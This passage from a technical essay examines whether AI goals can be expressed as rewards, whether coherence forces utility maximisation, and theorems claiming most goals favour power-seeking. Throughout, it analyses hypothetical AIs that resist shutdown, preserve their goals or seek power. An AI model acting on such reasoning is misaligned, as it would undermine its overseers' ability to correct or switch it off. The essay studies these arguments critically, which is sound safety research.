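| Coffee and coffee | Yes | M(coffee) + E(coffee) |
| Tea and tea | Yes | M(tea) + E(tea) |
| Coffee and tea | No | M(coffee) + E(tea) |
| Tea and coffee | No | M(tea) + E(coffee) |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to M(coffee) + M(tea) + E(coffee) + E(tea), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have a larger total. The totals are equal, so no Markov reward can express the task, whatever the discount factor.

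In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the reverse of this case, in which only mixing is acceptable. They also give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. Such tasks don't seem to be rare. When they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every condition they tried included some sets that no reward could express, and there were more of these when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does.

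A Markov reward can express "always coffee" by giving 1 for coffee and −1 for anything else, and it can express "always tea" the same way. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that this works for any single policy of this kind. So Markov reward can express each of two goals and still be unable to express "one or the other". The "or" worked in the food hall because each trip ended with one drink, which could be judged by itself. Here, whether an evening coffee is acceptable depends on what Ruth had in the morning.

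One remedy is to record the morning's drink in the state. "Evening after coffee" and "evening after tea" then become separate states, and the robot can get a reward for matching. Another remedy is to use several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some multidimensional reward picks out exactly that set. For Ruth, one reward could count morning coffees minus evening coffees, and a second could count evening coffees minus morning coffees. If the counts are suitably weighted to correct for discounting, both totals are at least zero only if the drinks match.

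Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a Markov reward can represent a person's preferences if and only if five conditions hold. These preferences are among histories, which are finite records of observations and actions, and among gambles over histories. The result allows the discount factor to vary from step to step.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
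|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Ruth has no ranking of a very good espresso and a very good Darjeeling |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle | A group prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | The best coffee within an average budget |
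| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | Obeying a shutdown order matters more than any amount of coffee |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | The same drink in the morning and the evening |

Ruth's headache test breaks the last condition because an evening coffee is better than an evening tea after a morning coffee, but worse after a morning tea. Multiplying the gap between the two evening drinks by a factor from 0 to 1 can shrink or remove it, but can't reverse it.

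The first four conditions are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history. Each step's reward is then the change in utility that the step brings. But an agent may need unlimited memory to calculate it, and this reward still can't represent goals that leave options unranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also objects that rewards in general exclude incomparable values from the start.

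### Goals as programs

A program can calculate a score from a whole record of events, so it can easily compare Ruth's morning and evening drinks. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, used programs to study the goals people invent for themselves. They asked people to make up single-player games with a scoring system, and translated the games into a small programming language with operations for combining conditions and specifying the order of events. They then built a model that generates new programs in this language. Human evaluators could not tell the model's games from human ones when the model's games came from parts of the program space that also contained human examples. This is good evidence that the language captures the kinds of goals people invent when they play, but it may not capture the goals they pursue in the rest of their lives.

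Language models can now write such programs from ordinary instructions. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes a system for simulated physics puzzles and pool. Given a goal such as potting the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion, a language model writes a program that combines several yes-or-no tests on a record of the simulation. The program reports whether the shot succeeded and gives partial credit from 0 to 1. The tests come from a fixed library of patterns, but the system can combine them into goals that are not on a fixed list.

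Representing goals as programs also changes the prior over them. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the goals are still countable, and a theorist can list them starting with the shortest program. But the list is infinite, and equal probabilities for infinitely many goals can't add up to 1. Some goals must be more probable than others, and theorists usually favour those with short programs.

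Suppose the language has 16 words and every string of words is a valid goal. If each one-word goal has probability 1/32 and each extra word divides the probability by 32, the probabilities of all goals add up to 1. The rule "coffee before noon, otherwise tea" might take six words, while a table that names a drink for each of 21 times in the week takes 21. The rule therefore starts out about 4 × 10²² times as probable as any particular table. This lets an observer who infers Ruth's goal from her behaviour consider billions of context-dependent goals without giving them all equal weight. Some arguments about whether training produces deceptive AI also use such priors.

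Such a prior is also less sensitive to how the theorist divides up the outcomes. Under a uniform prior over outcomes, adding a second coffee mug made it more likely that Ruth's favourite drink was coffee. In a language of programs, the theorist can add words for the mugs and leave "coffee", "tea" and "water" equally short, so the three drinks stay equally likely.

The choice of vocabulary still matters. If the language had a single word for "coffee before noon, otherwise tea", that goal would start out as probable as plain "coffee". Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another lengthens the shortest program for any goal by at most a fixed amount, because a program in the new language can include a translator for the old one. That amount is small relative to a very long program, but a translator may be thousands of times longer than any rule about what Ruth drinks.

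## The argument that coherent agents maximise a utility function

Ruth's goals depend on the time of day, combine smaller goals and leave some drinks unranked. According to a well-known argument, a sufficiently capable AI would revise goals like these until it maximised a single utility function, because keeping them would make it lose things it values. If the argument is right, a theorist who gives an advanced AI one utility function over a fixed list of outcomes is only giving it the kind of goals it would eventually have anyway.

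### Paying to go round in a circle

The argument builds on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. These are also the first four of Bowling and colleagues' conditions for Markov reward. The theorem doesn't cover what happens to an agent that violates the axioms, but money-pump arguments are meant to show that such an agent will end up worse off.

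Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive round in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by their own standards. Competitors in markets and in evolution punish only the weaknesses they have found. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI would look for every possible weakness in itself and fix those that did not take too many resources to fix, so in the limit it would become a rational economic agent. He expects even a chess robot of this kind to resist being switched off, because it could not win any more games if it were off.

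Yudkowsky makes the same case with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because the strategy of keeping the first slice would have left them strictly better off.

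The reasoning is convincing when an agent has one clear aim. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he spends $600,000 to save a life in one ward and refuses to spend $400,000 to save a life in another, moving the money would save more lives. So even if he has no price in mind, his spending must fit a single price per life, apart from complications when an option is too large for the remaining budget.

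Yudkowsky also gives a money pump for agents that break the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which means 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), so no utility function satisfies both.

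Yudkowsky exploits this with a coin toss and a switch set to "certain $1 million". The player gets whatever the switch selects if the coin lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to move the switch to the other gamble, which gives a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, the player prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

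Yudkowsky describes such demonstrations in a footnote as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument.

### Two drinks that Ruth can't rank

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems that AI safety researchers usually cite and finds that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume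 the fourth axiom, completeness.

Ruth breaks the completeness axiom. Suppose she has a fresh espresso (A). She prefers it to the same espresso when lukewarm (A−), but she can't rank a good Darjeeling (B) against either. She has no reason to refuse if somebody offers her the Darjeeling for her fresh espresso, or if they then offer her the lukewarm espresso for the Darjeeling. After both trades, she has A− when she could have kept A.

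The pizza eater's preferences require each swap, but Ruth could decline either of hers without acting against any preference. Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Ruth has given up a fresh espresso, so she refuses the lukewarm one and drinks her Darjeeling, though she still has no ranking of espresso and Darjeeling.

The policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose the policy rules out the lukewarm espresso, and the only other drink left is one she likes even less. By transitivity, that drink is also worse than the fresh espresso she gave up. She would have foreseen that every remaining option would be worse than the fresh espresso, and so would have kept it.

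The policy requires memory. Ruth may swap the Darjeeling for a lukewarm espresso if she started with the Darjeeling, but not if she gave up a fresh espresso to get it. So someone who leaves a goal partly specified and wants to avoid losses has to let her choices depend on what happened earlier. A model with a single state for "has Darjeeling" can't represent this dependence.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under Thornley's post that a plain-English summary of a theorem need not list every assumption. He also proved a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between worlds. If nobody can extract money from this agent by taking it through a cycle of switches, its preferences contain no cycles of three worlds. Shah acknowledged that pricing every switch already assumes completeness. Thornley answered that ruling out cycles falls well short of showing that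 an agent maximises expected utility. They agreed about the mathematics but not about whether earlier authors had made a mistake. The philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument from exploitation, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), and concluded that it fails to show that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves theorems that support the reply to the money pump. His agent chooses among the plans it currently finds acceptable, ruling out any that it earlier ranked below another of them. He proves that this agent never takes a sure loss, whether or not its preferences would force it to, and never passes up a sure gain. The result holds under uncertainty. Preferences needn't be fully transitive, as long as no cycle of them contains a strict preference. If the agent picks its favourite plan afresh at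 each step, the result also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That condition isn't needed if the agent works backwards from the end of the problem.

### A committee with vetoes

An agent can violate completeness and still have orderly preferences. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) credits Dubra and colleagues (2004) with showing that such an agent can follow a rule of unanimity among a set of utility functions, preferring one gamble to another when every function gives the first a higher expected value. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, reaches a similar result from different axioms and shows that the set is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members.

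Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes this kind of agent as a committee of subagents, each of which has its own utility function and can veto any change that lowers its score. One member of Ruth's committee might care about alertness and the other about calm:

| Drink | Alertness | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh espresso | 3 | 1 |
| Lukewarm espresso | 2 | 0.5 |
| Darjeeling | 1 | 3 |

Both members approve a swap from lukewarm to fresh espresso. The first vetoes any swap from espresso to Darjeeling, and the second vetoes any swap back. Ruth therefore keeps whichever she has, and she never pays for a series of swaps that leaves her with the drink she started with. Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that a finite committee is enough if the number of options is finite. His main example is a financial market, which is hard to exploit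 but generally has no utility function of its own, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, and that depends on earlier trades.

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees last. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members would do better by signing a contract that completes their preferences. Its example uses pizza toppings, but Ruth's drinks work too. Suppose she starts half her days with a lukewarm espresso and half with a Darjeeling, and then gets one offer, equally likely to be a fresh espresso or a Darjeeling. Under the contract, the first member stops vetoing swaps from lukewarm espresso to Darjeeling, and the second stops vetoing swaps from Darjeeling to fresh espresso.

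| | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with lukewarm espresso | 25% | 0% |
| Ends with fresh espresso | 25% | 50% |
| Ends with Darjeeling | 50% | 50% |
| Average alertness | 1.75 | 2 |
| Average calm | 1.875 | 2 |

The chance of Darjeeling stays the same, all the lukewarm espresso becomes fresh espresso, and both members gain. If offers of fresh espresso were three times as common as offers of Darjeeling, the second member would be worse off under this contract. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. Here, the second member's concession would take effect only with probability 1/3, which keeps the chance of Darjeeling at 50%. Once both concessions take effect, the committee ranks fresh espresso above Darjeeling and Darjeeling above lukewarm espresso, so its preferences are complete.

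Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge some gaps in the argument. The members think only one swap ahead when they trade but much further ahead when they sign. They must also agree on which offers are likely. A more basic limitation is that the gain comes from removing the vetoes. If Ruth treats unranked drinks as open to exchange and plans ahead, she can accept both swaps without a contract, as Thornley's policy permits, and get the same result. The argument therefore gives a committee with vetoes a reason to complete its preferences, but not every agent with incomplete preferences is such a committee.

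A related worry is that Ruth's past refusals might gradually settle every open comparison, until she acts as if her preferences were complete. This matters for safety because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with no ranking between being switched off earlier and later, so that they would not give anything up to influence the off switch. Petersen argues that an agent aware of all its possible options doesn't complete its preferences this way, because it picks a whole plan at the outset, when several plans are acceptable. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it sets off towards the hay, but it still chose the direction arbitrarily. Petersen also proves that for an agent unaware of what lies ahead, no completion occurs unless new options appear. If they do, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how much completion can occur.

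A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the paper's choice rule just makes the agent complete all its preferences at the first step. How much that matters for shutdown depends on how the agent makes its first choice. If it picks arbitrarily, it has no lasting reason to protect itself, but it would have one if it habitually broke ties in favour of staying on.

Incomplete preferences also leave it unclear how to choose between gambles. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed cups holds espresso and which holds Darjeeling, and the left cup comes with ten pence. The left cup gives Ruth the same chance of each drink as the right cup, plus ten pence, so it seems she should prefer it. But whichever way the coin landed, she is comparing one drink plus ten pence with the other drink, and she has no preference between those. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue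 in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that she should prefer the left cup. The committee model gives the same answer if both members value the ten pence.

### Putting the context into the outcome

Ruth wants coffee at work and tea at home. She might pay a penny each evening to swap coffee for tea, and another each morning to swap back. Each penny gets her the drink she wants at the time, but on a list that contains only "coffee" and "tea", she seems to be paying to end up where she started.

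The best general defence of the goal list is to redescribe the outcomes. If the list holds "coffee at work", "tea at work", "coffee at home" and "tea at home", a utility function can assign 1 to coffee at work and tea at home, and 0 to the other two. Ruth's behaviour then maximises expected utility, and the pennies she pays get her outcomes she prefers. Outcomes can be redescribed in the same way to include moods, company and the weather. The method also handles her headache test, because a utility function over whole days can assign 1 to any day on which the morning and evening drinks match.

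Wentworth considers a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after leaving Washington but Boston to New York after leaving Philadelphia. He makes these preferences consistent by redescribing "New York" as two states, according to where the traveller came from. Redescription can also reconcile the two preferences about millions of dollars, if winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed million is worse than winning nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky considers a similar defence and accepts that people may value the feeling of certainty, but doubts that a minute of it is worth giving up a good chance of a much larger prize.

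Redescribing the outcomes also makes the pizza eater's choices coherent. If a mushroom slice at the start and a mushroom slice after three swaps count as different outcomes, someone who prefers the second has paid a penny for something they wanted. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah points out that for any behaviour, a utility function can assign 1 to the history that the behaviour produces and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility under some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

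A utility function can give the chess robot one point for every step at which it does what its program dictates. Following the program is then the best choice after any history, so whatever the robot would have done in other circumstances also maximises that function. If outcomes can be whole histories, the claim that an AI will maximise some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour, and it can't be used to show that a chess robot will resist being switched off. Separate theorems deal with which utility functions favour gaining power.

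Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah's pessimism about what coherence arguments imply. An agent that already has preferences about the world may sometimes undermine them. If it notices and corrects this, it will pursue those preferences more consistently, even though coherence alone doesn't determine what they are. This seems right, but the argument then depends heavily on the agent's existing preferences. Shah also thinks there are plausible arguments for goal-directed AI that don't depend on coherence.

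Another response is to restrict the outcomes. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider a world in which every action's result is certain and the agent values only the state at some final time. If the agent strictly prefers one drink to the other and could reach either coffee or tea from each of two starting points, it can't finish with coffee from one and tea from the other. Coherence now excludes some behaviour, but the restriction also excludes people who care about the order of events, such as Ruth on a day when she wants coffee and then tea.

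The philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes a principle between these extremes. Under it, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular unless staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's principle allows this distinction if it is rational to care about cowardice.

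The principle also allows "coffee at work", since Ruth needs to stay awake there, and it seems to exclude "a mushroom slice after three swaps". But applying it requires a view about what it is rational to care about, which the axioms were supposed to avoid. Most people share enough views about drinks and cowardice to apply the principle to each other. Nobody has a comparable basis for deciding which distinctions an unfamiliar AI may reasonably care about, so the principle is hardest to use on the systems the argument is meant to describe.

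### How many rankings fit any behaviour

A theorist might prefer to keep the description of outcomes fixed and give the agent several simple rankings, with the situation determining which one applies. Shard-like models do something similar. This approach can also become empty, because with enough rankings it can fit any behaviour, and economists have worked out how many rankings that takes.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) starts with N options and a choice function, which records the one option a person would pick from each possible menu. A set of rankings explains the function if, for each menu, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above everything else on that menu. Suppose a diner picks chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking explains this, because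 someone with one ranking who picks steak from the longer menu must also pick it from the shorter one. Two rankings can explain it, one for menus with frog's legs and another for menus without. The diner may reason that a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a good steak.

Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choice function. To see why, suppose Ruth picks water from the full menu. Each other drink gets a ranking with that drink first and water second. If she picks coffee from some menu, the coffee ranking explains it. If she picks water from a smaller menu, at least one drink is missing, and the ranking headed by that drink explains the choice.

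With three drinks, there are 24 possible choice functions. Only 6 of them can be explained by a single ranking, and the rest require two. With four drinks, there are 20,736 choice functions. Only 24 of them can be explained by a single ranking, but none requires more than three.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options N grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero. For 20 drinks, 19 rankings can explain every choice function, but the bound in their proof shows that 18 or fewer can explain less than 0.2% of them. If a few rankings fit all of somebody's choices among the 20 drinks, those choices follow a real pattern.

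A few rankings may fit a person's choices without being the reason for them. If someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake, explaining their choices requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up, where N is the number of slices, all of different sizes. Eight slices require three rankings. But this person probably wants a lot of cake without looking greedy. Kalai and colleagues agree with the economist Amartya Sen that an observer who knows about this motive should include it in the description of the outcomes, even when a few rankings would fit. As with Broome's principle, the observer needs information beyond the choices themselves to know when to redescribe the outcomes.

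In this model, one ranking decides each choice. On a cold morning, however, several shards may influence Ruth at once. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) studies a closer match, in which several selves have their own preferences and a rule combines these into a decision. Ambrus and Rozen show that even a fully specified rule typically has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves. They measure how irregular a choice function is by counting its violations of the principle that removing unchosen options should not change the choice, which the diner breaks. The number of violations that a given rule is guaranteed to be able to explain grows linearly with the number of selves.

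Kalai and colleagues give an exact upper limit of N − 1 rankings when only one ranking applies at a time, however that ranking is selected. Ambrus and Rozen's result covers selves that act together, and it typically holds, but not for every rule. In both cases, a researcher who is free to add another ranking or self after each surprising choice can never be proved wrong.

A shard model therefore needs restrictions before it can explain behaviour. A researcher could fix the number of shards in advance, or require each one to have a simple trigger. Kalai and colleagues note that the diner's two rankings are convincing partly because it is easy to state when each applies. Evidence from inside a trained network about which shards are active would also help, because the researcher would not have inferred it from the choices the model is supposed to explain. Wentworth's committees rule out cycles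 however many members they have, but only if the list of states is fixed. If a theorist can split a state according to how the agent reached it, an agent that returns to the same state can be described as reaching a new one each time, so a committee can explain cycles too.

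## Theorems saying that most goals favour gaining power

Even if every capable AI maximises some utility function, that function might give it no reason to resist shutdown. The worry about power therefore also depends on the claim that most goals do give such a reason. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, a robot can't fetch Ruth's coffee, or achieve most other goals, after somebody has switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known formulation in 2012, listing means including survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, self-improvement, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these together as power.

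If most goals favour gaining power, researchers can predict something about an AI's behaviour without knowing its goals. To prove this claim, theorists must define "most", and they usually do so by counting goals.

### Swapping the numbers

Suppose Ruth's robot can accept shutdown, or stay on and bring her coffee, tea or water. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four outcomes. Shutdown is best in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18, or 3/4 of the total.

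Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed this idea into a formal theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using permutations, which reassign the same numbers to different outcomes. In any assignment where shutdown is best, swapping shutdown's number with coffee's makes coffee best, and the same works for tea and water. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore yields three that favour staying on, and no two shutdown-favouring assignments yield the same one.

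A reward function's orbit is the full set of its reassignments. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions agree with it as disagree. This definition doesn't need probabilities, but predicting what a particular AI will do requires them. Giving every function in an orbit the same probability applies the principle of indifference, but some functions are likelier than others because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers try to choose good ones.

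They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get reward from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and γ is close to 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. If it can choose which of two states to stay in, its power is 2/3, and with three states it is 3/4.

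Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have more power for most reward functions. They also show that, for most reward functions, agents that care only about their long-run average reward avoid ending up in any one particular state if they could settle in others. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so such agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, although few resemble the game's own score.

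However, most goals don't always favour the option that gives more power. Suppose a trolley beside the robot holds coffee and tea, while the kitchen has water and leads by a longer route to the same coffee and tea. The kitchen gives the robot more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but going there is best only if water is the best drink, which is true for one reward function in three. These numbers come from an example by Turner and colleagues. Their theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, with enough symmetry for the swaps to work.

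### Three kinds of shutdown

If the theorist instead lists shutdown in the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom as separate outcomes, three of the six outcomes are shutdowns, and the share of assignments that favour staying on falls from 3/4 to 1/2. With 30 kinds of shutdown, it would be 1/11. The share changes even though the robot and the house stay the same, because the theorist has divided up the outcomes differently.

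Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make AI harmless. But if a sensible agent would value Dreamland's states similarly because they are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

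The second answer seems right. A defender can add that a robot that stays on can affect things that goals are usually about, whereas one sheep differs little from another. This is plausible, but it is a substantive assumption about what AIs will care about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

### What an outcome records

Turner has also compared how strong the tendency is for different kinds of outcome. In his example, an agent sees a grid of black and white pixels and must flip one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later choices no longer affect what it sees. The table compares this move with flipping the second pixel first, on a four-pixel grid.

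| What gets a utility | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Reassignments that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent sees | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The state it ends up in | 1 | 16 | 16 in 17 |
| Everything it sees and does | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Half |

In the first row, each of the survivor's 49 remaining moves multiplies the number of possible histories by four. A less drastic first move that left two pixels working would still leave only 2⁴⁹ histories, and full control allows about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ times as many.

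The second row describes rewards over states. These add up over time, so the long-run average depends only on where the agent settles, and there are far fewer final states than histories. (Turner counts all 16 possible images. Since the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, it can in fact finish on only eight of them, which makes the share 8 in 9.)

In the third row, the dead agent still chooses pixels, though its choices have no effect, and each sequence of choices counts as a different outcome. Both first moves then lead to the same number of outcomes. Swapping the two sets of outcomes turns every utility function that favours dying into one that favours surviving, and vice versa, so the tendency to favour survival disappears. The best behaviour for a typical utility function of this kind looks like random twitching.

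Redescribing outcomes to include actions is also what made the chess robot coherent whatever it did. A theorist who does this to argue that every AI maximises a utility function can't then use this theorem to claim that most such functions favour survival, because the two steps need different lists of outcomes.

Chess programs show a related tendency, known as the Beal effect. The programs look several moves ahead and score the positions they could reach. When programmers replaced these scores with random numbers, programs that looked further ahead still beat those that looked fewer moves ahead. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain a very high random score, so the programs favoured moves that kept many later moves available, which is usually a good strategy.

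In 2023 Turner added a warning to his comparison, saying he still thought its technical claims were correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. He argued that real AI systems do not behave optimally and that a reward function is a means of changing a network during training, rather than a goal.

### Agents that do not maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result doesn't require a maximiser. The condition is retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision procedure's settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B. The procedure is n-fold retargetable if every setting that makes A more likely than B has n permutations that make B more likely, and all the resulting settings are different. At least n times as many settings in each orbit then favour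 B as favour A. Counting ties, B is at least as likely as A under at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in each orbit.

Suppose a robot's options are shutdown, coffee and tea, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows the chance that it stays on under four ways of choosing.

| Way of choosing | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 5 | Shutdown worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 0% | 100% | 100% |
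| Takes the worst option | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Noisily rational, with β = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| Picks at random among options worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A robot that seeks the worst option stays on just as often as one that seeks the best. The robot in the last row settles for any option that is good enough, and it never favours shutdown, though it is often neutral. A robot that always accepts shutdown, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

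A training process can also be retargetable, with the reward function as its setting. This partly answers Turner's warning, because the argument requires only that different rewards in training would have led to different behaviour, not that the trained system adopts the reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. An early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the items' values can't redirect it to other rooms. A better explorer could learn to fetch a sword from another room if swords were worth more than keys. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, so the tendency to seek power would grow with capability.

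### Desires drawn at random

A second approach puts a probability distribution over goals and calculates what a rational agent would probably do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that every outcome has the same expected value to the agent, that its value is as likely to be a given amount above this average as below it, and that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of any other. An outcome includes the choice the agent made, since agents may care about that too.

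An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two options if it has no later choices to make. For example, it is as likely to prefer shutdown as staying on if each leads to one fixed gamble over the future. However, Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions.

If the values of outcomes also follow the same bell curve, agents lean towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one button makes coffee, another makes tea, and a third is equally likely to make soup or juice. The third button's expected value is the average of two random values, so it is less often extreme. It is the best button about 30% of the time, and the other two are each best about 35% of the time. As the number of possible results from the third button grows, its chance of being best falls towards 25%, the lowest that Gallow's assumptions allow for one of three options.

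Agents also tend to preserve their desires. Suppose a robot can either keep its present desires and later choose between coffee and tea, or adopt new desires that will make it choose coffee. Keeping its desires leaves it two possible outcomes and changing them leaves it one, so it keeps them in two cases out of three.

The third bias is towards having more choices later. If a robot sees ten prizes one at a time and can take only one, then 90% of the time it passes up the first, because the best prize is probably still to come.

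Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Self-improvement may leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will do afterwards. Wanting more choices is also different from wanting to survive. Suppose a robot can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same decision again each time it survives. A robot with random desires is biased towards playing, because playing can lead to many more choices.

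This fits the permutation results better than it may seem. Ruth's robot usually does best by staying on because it can then choose among three drinks, which is a bias towards having choices later. The pixel agent in the third row has no such bias because it keeps making choices after it dies. If death ended its choices, most utility functions would favour surviving even when outcomes include actions.

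### When power cannot rank the options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about how goals are distributed. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He assumes a finite number of outcomes, at least three, and an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent's utility function comes from a symmetric distribution, which means that swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. The distribution must also give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and none to complete indifference.

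An agent's power depends on which lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. Tarsney considers four ways situation A could offer more power than situation B.

| Why A offers more power | Chance that a random agent chooses A over B |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and others too | More than half |
| B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's, so A allows a shift in any direction from each of them | 1 |
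| The first condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least half |
| The second condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | More than half |

In the second row, a robot can either leave Ruth's drink to chance, with coffee, tea and water equally likely, or gain the ability to raise the probability of any one of them to 50%. Unless it is indifferent among all three, it will prefer to gain that ability. Money and computing power might be useful in this way for many goals.

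The third row can leave the chance at exactly half. Suppose A offers two lotteries over coffee, tea and water, with chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), while B offers only (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Swapping coffee and tea turns B's lottery into A's first, so A offers more power. But water has the same chance in every lottery, so the agent chooses A if it prefers tea to coffee and B if it prefers coffee to tea.

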